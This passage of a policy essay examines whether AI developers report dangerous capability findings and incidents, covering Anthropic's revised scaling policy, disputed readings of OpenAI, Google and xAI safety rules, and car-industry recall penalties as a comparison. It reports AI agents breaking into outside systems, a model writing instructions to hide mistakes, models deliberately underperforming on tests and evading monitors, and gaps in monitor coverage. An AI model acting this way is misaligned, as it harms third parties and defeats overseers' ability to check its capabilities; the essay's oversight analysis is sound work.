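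This reasoning concerns incidents, but it seems to apply more strongly to capability findings. If criminals discover a trick that defeats every company's safeguards, all the companies gain from sharing it. But a finding that halts one company's best model hurts that company and may help its competitors. If reporters need incentives when their interests differ from the authority's, a developer with such a finding needs them more than most.

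Bommasani and colleagues favour a mixed system, with mandatory reports where information matters most and incentives for voluntary reports elsewhere. For example, they suggest exempting a developer from mandatory incident reporting if it does enough verifiable testing before release and publishes a summary. This would reward testing directly, which few other proposals do. However, it could leave the authority worse off, because it would lose incident reports from a developer whose tests had missed something. A bolder reward would imitate competition law, where authorities often forgive the first member of a cartel to confess.

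### Stop depending on the developer

The first two approaches leave the developer in control of the information. Others would rather get it from people who don't bear the burden of the restriction, mainly employees and outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues cite the energy industry as a warning, because its companies understood the effects of fossil fuels on the climate better than the public did and didn't fully share what they knew. They argue that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence they needed. They call the general approach "trust but verify", and Encode AI (2025), which co-sponsored SB 53, used the same phrase to support the bill.

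Bommasani and colleagues value outside testers for more than their independence. They think developers can't fully understand the risks of such a new technology by themselves. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs, and they have more varied backgrounds and expertise than a developer's own staff. Outside testers could therefore find dangers that an entirely honest company had overlooked.

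Many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, and a tester who ignores them may lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect independent testers from developers. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues propose would instead protect developers from liability. Bommasani and colleagues also want a system for passing testers' results to everyone who may need to act, because several models can share the same weakness. Testers who only use released models will find some dangers too late, so many supporters also want access before release, perhaps through evaluators embedded in the company.

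Employees can see things that outside testers can't, such as a decision to stop testing early. In 2024, several current and former employees of leading AI companies called for a right to warn the public about the risks of advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggest that policymakers consider broader protection for good-faith reports of risk. SB 53 narrows the gap by making published policies binding, but a Larkfield employee who watched the team stop at sixteen break-ins would probably still have nothing illegal to report.

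This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require Larkfield's executives to be honest or curious. If employees and outside testers raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 80%, the penalty needed to make Larkfield report would fall from $10 billion to $3.75 billion. Outside testers could also find a dangerous capability that Larkfield had chosen not to look for, so Larkfield would have less to gain from skipping its own tests.

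### Loosen the link between finding and halt

The remaining approach is to reduce the cost of the restriction. Suppose that a finding obliged Larkfield to spend $0.3 billion on safeguards but didn't stop its work. A penalty of $1 billion would then be enough to make it report. Testing honestly would cost it an expected $0.06 billion, well below the $0.4 billion that the knowledge is worth to it, so it would test even with no penalty for skipping the test. A milder restriction therefore gets Larkfield to both test and report, but it leaves the model in use.

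Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, has described how a severe restriction can affect a company's judgement. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026) explained his reasons for the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on February 24, 2026, the same day as the new policy. He stressed that the views were his own and not the company's.

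The old policy's next thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. The policy gave little detail about the safeguards these would require, but people generally understood them to mean protecting the company's models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build security that strong in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting deployment tightly enough to have a similar effect.

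Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a model over one of these lines could be extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but he wishes the company had not been under that pressure.

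Karnofsky's testimony that the incentive exists is unusually direct, and he was well placed to feel it, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic hid or softened a finding. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, which gave him a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. As an employee, he also had a reason to defend the company's past decisions.

Karnofsky also thinks that a halt would have achieved little. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed low risk. More than nine months and a large randomised trial later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic's own announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports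 that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. A company that stopped on such evidence might simply fall behind, and Karnofsky expects that most people would see it as crying wolf.

He doesn't conclude that findings should have no consequences. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons much harder to defeat, by giving staff across the company a shared goal that was difficult but achievable. He thinks the later thresholds failed because nobody could meet their requirements in time.

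Anthropic's replacement policy dropped the implied promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. According to GovAI, the company introduced two documents to compensate. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for safety work, which are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to continue. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic determines they pose significant extra risks. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because their writers no longer have to show that the company has met a particular standard.

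GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to support it, preferring an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They compare the change with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind its competitors, or it could have relied on an escape clause that already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They argue that relying on the clause would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

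Anthropic still has some of the old incentive to avoid calling a model "highly capable", because its remaining promises to delay apply only to such models. That label also helps determine when an outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted Risk Report. GovAI notes that the company largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Many critics see the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said people had relied on it when making career decisions. A further objection was that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment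 whenever it likes.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true. The policy had always contained an escape clause, but GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause was binding.

Critics also object that the change will weaken the effect of future reports. A pause is costly, so it shows that a company believes its own warning. GovAI doubts that the public or regulators would react the same way to a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway. Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought Anthropic should respond to the pressure by campaigning much harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Karnofsky himself agrees that society can't leave the matter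 to the companies.

Part of his defence is that dropping the promise gives up little, since he predicts that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI briefly paused over Astra six months later, but this weakens his argument only slightly because the pause was partly a response to a security breach.

### Questions that divide them

All four approaches assume that developers hold back findings, or will once the restrictions become burdensome enough. If developers already report promptly, loosening the restrictions would reduce safety without improving reporting. Karnofsky describes strong pressure but gives no example of a suppressed finding, so his account isn't enough to show whether the assumption is true.

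Compulsion also depends on whether penalties can match what a developer could lose by reporting. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis, while Alaga and Schuett think a pause could cost a developer billions. A penalty that small can work only if the law's other effects, such as bad publicity or lost government contracts, provide most of the deterrence.

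A safe harbour might produce many reports but not the serious ones, because a company can use it to report minor problems while keeping quiet about the finding that would halt its best model. A reward for reporting first could draw out more, but only if the company fears that a competitor or an employee will report before it does. Competitors rarely see each other's test results, so the reward's effect depends largely on whether employees are willing to come forward.

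Outside testing depends on the testers' skill as well as their access. Even Larkfield's own team stopped testing before it had found everything its model could do. If outsiders with less time and weaker tools find even less, their results will be misleading, and people will trust those results more because the testers are independent.

The hardest disagreement is over how severe a restriction can be before developers stop reporting what would trigger it. Karnofsky thinks a single company cannot impose a years-long halt on itself without distorting its judgement. His critics worry that restrictions a company would willingly accept will be too mild to contain a dangerous model.

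## What AI developers have reported and how fast

If restrictions give developers a strong reason to avoid findings of dangerous capabilities, outsiders should be able to see some of the effects. They can rarely detect a hidden test result, but they can often see when a company interprets its own safety rules narrowly. Between August 2025 and February 2026, xAI, Google and OpenAI each released a model that critics said broke the company's own rules. But OpenAI also announced twice in 2026 that a model might have a dangerous capability before the company was sure.

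### Disputed readings of the rules

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The framework lists each capability threshold with the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk, but the required safeguards include protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, without that condition.

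OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed next to it, and that risk depends on autonomy. But anyone who read only the list of requirements would conclude that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs the safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 revision, gave the rule this stricter reading, qualified with "probably". The hedge supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, but the post also suggests that the stricter reading came naturally to an outsider.

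In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI explains that it had recently noticed the ambiguity. The report's indirect evidence about long-range autonomy is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" when the model attacked simulated networks, and a US government testing centre saw it keep making progress over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

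To comply with the stricter reading, OpenAI would probably have had to build better monitoring or limit how widely its own researchers used the model. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

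Google's dispute was over whether it had to retest an updated model. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that this improvement called for new safety evaluations. She quotes a commitment in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

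A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published separate safety documents for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, Google had pointed to tests of the newer model's predecessor.

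Google's first answer would be weak even if it were accurate, because the same model can do much more when it has longer to reason, and the commitment that Gallagher quotes concerns performance. Google DeepMind had assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that assessment may understate what a stronger mode can do. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Deep Think describes benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, code and science, which don't directly measure whether Deep Think could help people build such weapons.

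Some evidence also favours Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that the company held back the original Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing before its full release. Google has since revised its framework, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the new version clearer about when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

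xAI had a numerical limit and still found room for interpretation. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. False statements may matter less in a tool that mainly writes code, but Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do.

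xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. A result that close proves little either way. If the test had a thousand questions, chance alone could easily move the score by one or two percentage points.

In each of these disputes, the company settled a doubt about its own rules in favor of release, as one would expect given the incentive. But a watchdog picked these cases because it objected to them, and nobody has counted how often a company quietly chose the stricter reading. The disputes also don't amount to concealment, since OpenAI had published its finding, xAI's score was public, and anyone could see Deep Think's jump in performance.

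### Findings announced before they were certain

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could no longer rule out that level of capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. OpenAI was much more tentative about this rating than about the safeguards that followed from it. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's tests, which cover solving hacking puzzles, exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking simulated networks. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient.

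The company could have interpreted its results more narrowly. The model failed three of the fifteen simulated network scenarios, although its 80% success rate was up from about 53% for its predecessor. The simulations also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected network would have. Larkfield used weaker excuses than these to call its result inconclusive.

OpenAI also scored its tests in ways that made it more likely to find a dangerous capability, which is the opposite of what a company trying to stay below a threshold would do. The model passed a network scenario if it succeeded in any one of sixteen attempts. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts the model's refusals to answer biology questions as successes, so that a model trained to refuse doesn't look less capable than it is.

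The High rating seems to have placed a real but fairly small burden on OpenAI, far smaller than a halt would have been. OpenAI had already spent months preparing safeguards, and outside testers had spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat part of them. It released the model with that rating. Customers who often used the riskier cybersecurity functions had to verify their identity, and OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Legitimate users also faced false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about three-quarters of the responses that OpenAI's monitor flagged were acceptable.

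Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, is a harder test of the incentive because a Critical rating can halt development. After a few days of tests, OpenAI reached a preliminary conclusion about the model on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day. The public therefore heard about the possible finding almost as soon as the company's leaders did.

OpenAI then gathered stronger evidence, which *Path to Astra* describes. Astra earned a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from twenty recently disclosed flaws. Expert testers also watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1. It released the model on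 September 3, which was 27 days after its first announcement.

Besides pausing some Astra workloads, OpenAI accepted other costs during those weeks:

- It delayed parts of the model's development and release.
- It extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it was checking.
- At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work by other customers.

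OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Part of that cost came from the Hugging Face break-in rather than from the finding. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

By September 3, OpenAI was calling Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had strengthened its protections against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the restriction in weeks. That is a much smaller loss than the years-long halt Karnofsky feared, and the Astra case can't show whether OpenAI would have reported so quickly if it had expected such a halt.

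Concealment would also have been difficult. OpenAI had admitted in July that its models had broken into another company, so people were already watching its cyber capabilities. It planned to give government agencies and AI safety organisations access to Astra, and their testers might have reached the same conclusion. In the terms used for Larkfield, L was modest and p was probably high. Even a purely selfish company might have reported under those conditions, though not necessarily within a day.

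Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so the unnamed model had not received that label, even though it had helped carry out a real attack. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since hundreds of agents took part and success against one company does not prove that a model could attack many well-protected systems. Still, the attack was evidence of what the unnamed model could do, and OpenAI's public finding was about Astra.

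Like OpenAI, Anthropic acted before it was certain when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025. These precautionary decisions are evidence that developers will not always use uncertainty to avoid a finding. They are weaker evidence of how developers would act if a finding triggered severe restrictions, because in each case the developer could add safeguards and carry on.

### How quickly incidents came to light

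Incidents are better than findings for measuring reporting delay, because an incident happens on a specific date. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compiled a record of AI agents that broke rules during 2026. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or using websites. The paper draws mostly on developers' own reports, with some evidence from a victim, a government institute and independent investigators.

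The table covers seven entries from that record. It adds only the April date for Anthropic's tests, which comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A dash means that Lemieux and Abouzeid give no date or that the column does not apply.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to those affected | When it became public | Who revealed it first |
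|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | July 10–12 | Warning signs in late May; link to the break-in on July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI made the link | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| Three cases of Claude models reaching real systems during tests | From April | – | – | July 30 | Anthropic |
| A fourth such case | – | In a review after the first search | – | By September 9 | Anthropic |
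| Attempts to exploit three public data providers | May 25 to June 21 | – | – | By the end of September | Transluce, a research organisation |
| An OpenAI model's use of a leaked access key | May 15 | – | – | By the end of September | OpenAI |
| Instructions to hide mistakes, written by GPT-5.6 Sol in training | – | Six weeks later | – | By the end of September | OpenAI |
| Unsanctioned actions by agents in UK government tests | July 25–28 | – | – | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |

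OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, one day after it linked the attack to its agents and nine days after the attack ended. But Lemieux and Abouzeid report that an internal team had noticed problematic behaviour by late May, and that nobody responded adequately. Counting from then, the delay was about eight weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had responded poorly to early warnings.

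Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly five days before OpenAI did, without knowing which model was responsible. Its own security system had also fallen short, because it detected the attack but did not rate the alert serious enough to page the on-call staff. Rules that require a developer to report soon after discovery would have helped little here, because the long delay came before OpenAI understood what it had found.

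If Anadolu's date is right, Anthropic's disclosure was slower, coming on July 30, at least three months after the earliest of the three cases. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, so it may have searched its records because of the Hugging Face news. Lemieux and Abouzeid credit Anthropic itself with finding the cases, even though outside organisations had been affected, so victims evidently can't always be relied on to report incidents.

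Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had described the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased. The facts about what the models had done stayed the same, but the new explanation was less comfortable for a company that sells them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and the episode is a reason to treat any developer's first explanation as provisional.

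Transluce found the attempts on public data providers by analysing records on a public website. It linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. This attribution is likely but not certain. None of the attempts succeeded. CNA reported on September 16 that outside researchers had identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents, and that no broad US law required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

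The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its report seven days after its tests ended. Its speed isn't directly comparable with a developer's, because it had designed the tests, was watching for problems and had less to lose from the findings.

### Undercounting and concealed findings

Developers have published fewer incidents than occurred, partly because their own monitoring was incomplete. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosures. In August, OpenAI confirmed more generally that it had not monitored every training run or every use of models with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

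A monitor that covers 20% of samples would probably catch a habit that a model repeats often, but it could easily miss a single serious act. If it picks samples at random and recognises every problem it sees, it has a 20% chance of catching a problem that occurs in one sample. The chance rises to about 49% if the problem occurs in three samples and about 89% if it occurs in ten.

Other searches had similar gaps. Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four cases now known, and the company's later monitoring still did not cover all internal use. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets later found by a more careful reconstruction of the attack. Transluce's work moved the earliest known activity by such agents back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025.

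OpenAI has said its review is unfinished. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the company expected to spend months going through its logs and was notifying dozens of third parties. It also warned readers not to treat its published reports as a measure of how often models misbehave. OpenAI was candid about these limits, and the record from 2026 is likely to grow as the review continues.

Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their collection includes only cases that somebody observed and disclosed. The developers' reports don't give the total number of runs, so it isn't known how many passed without trouble. The UK institute's report does give a total, and it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions across its 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers'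 cyber safeguards, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary use.

A company may disclose more incidents because it looks harder for them, not because it behaves worse. OpenAI accounts for much of the record partly because it published many of its own cases. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they admit would punish the ones that search their logs.

Capability findings are harder still to count, because a model may not show testers everything it can do. Apollo Research examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In later tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring and found that it could deliberately underperform without being detected. These results make a low score less reassuring, though they don't show that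 Astra deliberately underperformed in the tests that determined its rating.

No case described here involves a developer that made a finding and then hid it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a hidden finding is to be discovered. If developers had concealed five findings, and each had an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance that all five would still be secret is about 17%. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, as it might be when a company has recorded a dangerous result as inconclusive, all five would still be secret about 77% of the time. With ten concealed findings, all ten would still be secret about 60% of the time.

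## What penalties for concealment achieved in the car industry

Nobody has yet proved that an AI developer hid a finding of a dangerous capability, so evidence on whether punishing concealment works has to come from other industries. American carmakers are a useful case, because they have a legal duty to report safety defects and several have broken it. Reporting is also expensive for them, since a manufacturer that reports a defect has to recall the cars and pay for the repairs. A recall is therefore a restriction triggered by disclosure, though it is milder than a halt because the company can go on selling its other models.

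### The law that followed the Firestone failures

In the 1990s Ford fitted Firestone tyres as standard on the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. The tread separated from some of these tyres and the vehicles rolled over, killing or seriously injuring people (McDonald, 2001). At the time, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations was less than $1 million, and there was no criminal penalty. Congress responded with the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000).

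The Act gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, much more information. A manufacturer that decides on a safety recall abroad and sells a similar vehicle in America must tell the US government within five working days. Manufacturers must also file early-warning data every quarter, including claims that a defect killed or injured someone, and counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints and reports of failures from the field. A separate NHTSA rule requires manufacturers to report a known safety defect within five days.

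Early-warning data can expose a defect that the manufacturer hasn't admitted or hasn't noticed. A similar rule for AI would make Larkfield hand over its test logs, including the crashed simulations, even though it had recorded its model as below the threshold. But Congress barred NHTSA from using the early-warning rules to demand records that a manufacturer doesn't have. This limit does little harm with cars, because injured customers and their lawyers create records whether or not the manufacturer looks for a problem. An AI developer that had skipped a test would have no results from it to hand over.

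The Act capped civil penalties at $15 million for a related series of violations. It also allowed up to 15 years in prison for anyone who deliberately misled the government, in the required reports, about defects that had killed or seriously injured someone. A safe harbour protects people who correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time, provided they didn't know when they broke the rule that doing so would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury. Congress postponed the criminal provision until the government had defined "a reasonable time". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Motor Vehicle Safety* rule (2001) supplied that definition.

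The safe harbour removes only the criminal penalty, so the recall still goes ahead. It doesn't protect anyone who knew that people would get hurt. The criminal provision would work poorly for AI because it covers only defects that have already caused death or serious injury, and a developer could hide a dangerous capability for years before anyone used it to hurt someone.

### What the companies withheld

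General Motors (GM) fitted some of its small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which could also disable the airbags. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, engineers knew the switch was weak before production began in 2002. When drivers reported stalling in 2004 and 2005, GM decided the stalling wasn't a safety problem. It sent dealers advice on how to reduce the risk and rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

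By the spring of 2012, GM staff knew that the switch could stop airbags from inflating and that people had died in crashes where it might have done so. They kept their investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, while the company worked out how to present the problem. GM told NHTSA in February 2014, about 20 months after the five-day reporting period should have started. During that time, its staff assured the regulator at least twice that GM acted promptly on safety defects.

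The recall grew to 2.59 million small cars. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, but its own compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by that June. In September, PropertyCasualty360's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) reported at least 124 deaths, and CBS News' *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches* reported at least 169.

The criminal charges against GM covered concealment only from the spring of 2012 onward. For years before that, the company had treated the stalling caused by its faulty ignition switches as an inconvenience, so it had not identified a safety defect that it had to report. That earlier failure may have done as much damage as the concealment.

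Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, is the closest parallel to an AI developer because it hid its own test results. Some of its inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas, ruptured during testing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* says that Takata knew about the failures from about 2000 and sent carmakers falsified reports that left some of them out. Executives discussed the falsification by email, and they kept withholding the real data after inflators began killing people on the road. By January 2017 the defect had killed at least 16 people worldwide, 11 of them in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017).

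The early-warning categories would not have revealed this directly, because they cover vehicles in use, not work in a supplier's laboratory. The carmakers depended on Takata's figures much as an AI authority would depend on a developer's.

Honda's failure was more mundane and probably more typical. Over roughly a decade, it reported 1,114 death and injury claims and left out 1,729, about three in five of the total, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. In an audit that Honda commissioned, *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, Klein (2014) traced 431 of the omissions to faults in how claims passed from the company's lawyers' database into its reports. A program forwarded a claim only if someone had filled in the date when Honda received it in writing, and staff often left this blank. The program also dropped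 claims filed under a broad heading such as "brakes", because nobody had matched the heading to one of the regulator's codes.

The other 1,298 were missing because of how Honda read the rules. Manufacturers had to report any "notice" they received in which someone blamed a defect for an injury. Honda reasoned that it hadn't received a notice if its own investigator had obtained the police report.

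Klein argues that Honda didn't set out to hide anything. The same database faults affected claims about outboard motors and pressure washers, which Honda had no duty to report, and the missing claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales. This argument is persuasive for the database faults, even though Honda was paying for the audit, but it doesn't apply to the narrow reading of "notice", which accounts for three-quarters of the missing claims.

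In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff noticed that about half a dozen incidents Honda had listed for a Takata recall were missing from its early-warning reports. They called Honda to ask why but never got a full answer. Honda ordered an audit of its safety reports in September 2014 and told NHTSA the preliminary results in October. According to Gardner Business Media's *Honda Launches Audit of Safety Reports to NHTSA*, Honda made the audit public a day after the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused it of delaying or hiding reports of incidents.

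Each of these companies faced evidence it didn't control. Crashes left wreckage, police reports, lawsuits and injured people. A dangerous capability may leave no such trace until somebody uses it. In the terms used for Larkfield, p is probably lower for an AI developer than for a carmaker, and even these carmakers kept defects or claims from the regulator for years.

### What the regulator did with its reports

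GM had given NHTSA plenty of evidence about the switch long before it admitted the defect. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined what happened to that evidence. From 2003 to 2013, GM filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the vehicles it later recalled. In one report, from March 2005, a GM employee described stalling on a highway after hitting the key holder with a knee. GM filed that report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a similar one under "Electrical", and a bulletin about the same problem under "Steering".

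NHTSA had 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 components and refused to advise manufacturers on which to use. Its staff believed that some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire".

The best chance to find the defect came in 2007. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off, and concluded that the switch had probably kept the airbags from opening. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed it but neither recorded the link between the switch and the airbags. That November the agency considered investigating the airbag failures but decided against it, without writing down why. An official asked staff to watch the problem, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

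NHTSA was badly equipped to handle the information it received. One employee was the first to read about 330 consumer complaints a day, and he spent roughly half his working time on them, which is less than a minute for each. Three staff members who analysed airbag incidents had no training in airbags. The people who interpreted statistical results had no background in statistics, and the agency hadn't worked out what its data would look like if there were no defects, so it couldn't tell signs of a defect from chance variation.

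NHTSA also rarely checked whether manufacturers' reports were complete. It could inspect their records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the data fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. In 2004 it discovered that one maker of recreational vehicles wasn't filing required data, but it did nothing until 2014. A follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that, even after the GM scandal, the agency had not carried out the training plan it wrote for its investigators.

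A larger penalty for withholding data would probably not have exposed the ignition switch defect any sooner, because the trooper's report was already in NHTSA's files. An AI authority that received an explicit finding from a developer would know what to look at. If it received raw test logs instead, it would need people who could interpret them, and the best of those people tend to work for the developers.

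### Penalties compared with the gains

Published figures allow only a rough comparison between what these companies paid and what they gained by keeping quiet.

| Company | Penalty | Known gain |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $900 million forfeited in 2015 | Under $2.6 million from not improving the key; no figure for the 20-month delay |
| Takata | $25 million fine and $975 million restitution in 2017 | More than a decade of sales; no figure |
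| Honda | Two civil penalties of $35 million each, announced in January 2015 | No figure |

The $2.6 million saving is an upper limit, assuming a dollar for each of the 2.59 million recalled cars. GM's penalty was nearly 350 times as large. On the simple pF calculation, which leaves out lawsuits, the saving made sense only if GM put its chance of paying such a penalty below about 0.3%.

In 2005, GM had little reason to expect a penalty of $900 million. The TREAD Act capped civil penalties at $15 million, so improving the key would have cost less than the expected penalty only if the chance of being penalised was above about 17%. Enforcement was also rare. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015), NHTSA issued more fines in 2014 than in its entire previous history. A penalty deters people only if they expect it when they make the decision, and the engineers who rejected the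 new key had in any case concluded that the problem wasn't a safety defect.

GM's gain from the later delay is harder to estimate. Its dealers kept selling used cars with the faulty switch for about a year, with certificates saying the ignition systems met safety standards. Delay could also make a recall cheaper, because at the time carmakers' duty to repair a car for free expired after ten years. But GM agreed to spend another $575 million settling lawsuits, so keeping quiet almost certainly lost it money.

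Takata paid long after the concealment began. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year would treat a $1 billion penalty due in 17 years as equivalent to about $270 million today, even if it were certain to be caught. The restitution was also far smaller than the damage to other companies. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Takata to pay $1B, plead guilty in US air bag probe*, an industry analyst called the payment "a drop in the bucket" compared with the billions that carmakers would spend on repairs.

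Honda's case is different because NHTSA didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Honda imposed two penalties, one for missing death and injury claims, which comes to about $20,000 a claim, and one for missing warranty claims and customer campaigns. Honda admitted that it had misinterpreted the term "notice". Kolt and colleagues' proposal to penalise negligent misreporting by AI developers would work in much the same way.

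### Prison for late reporting

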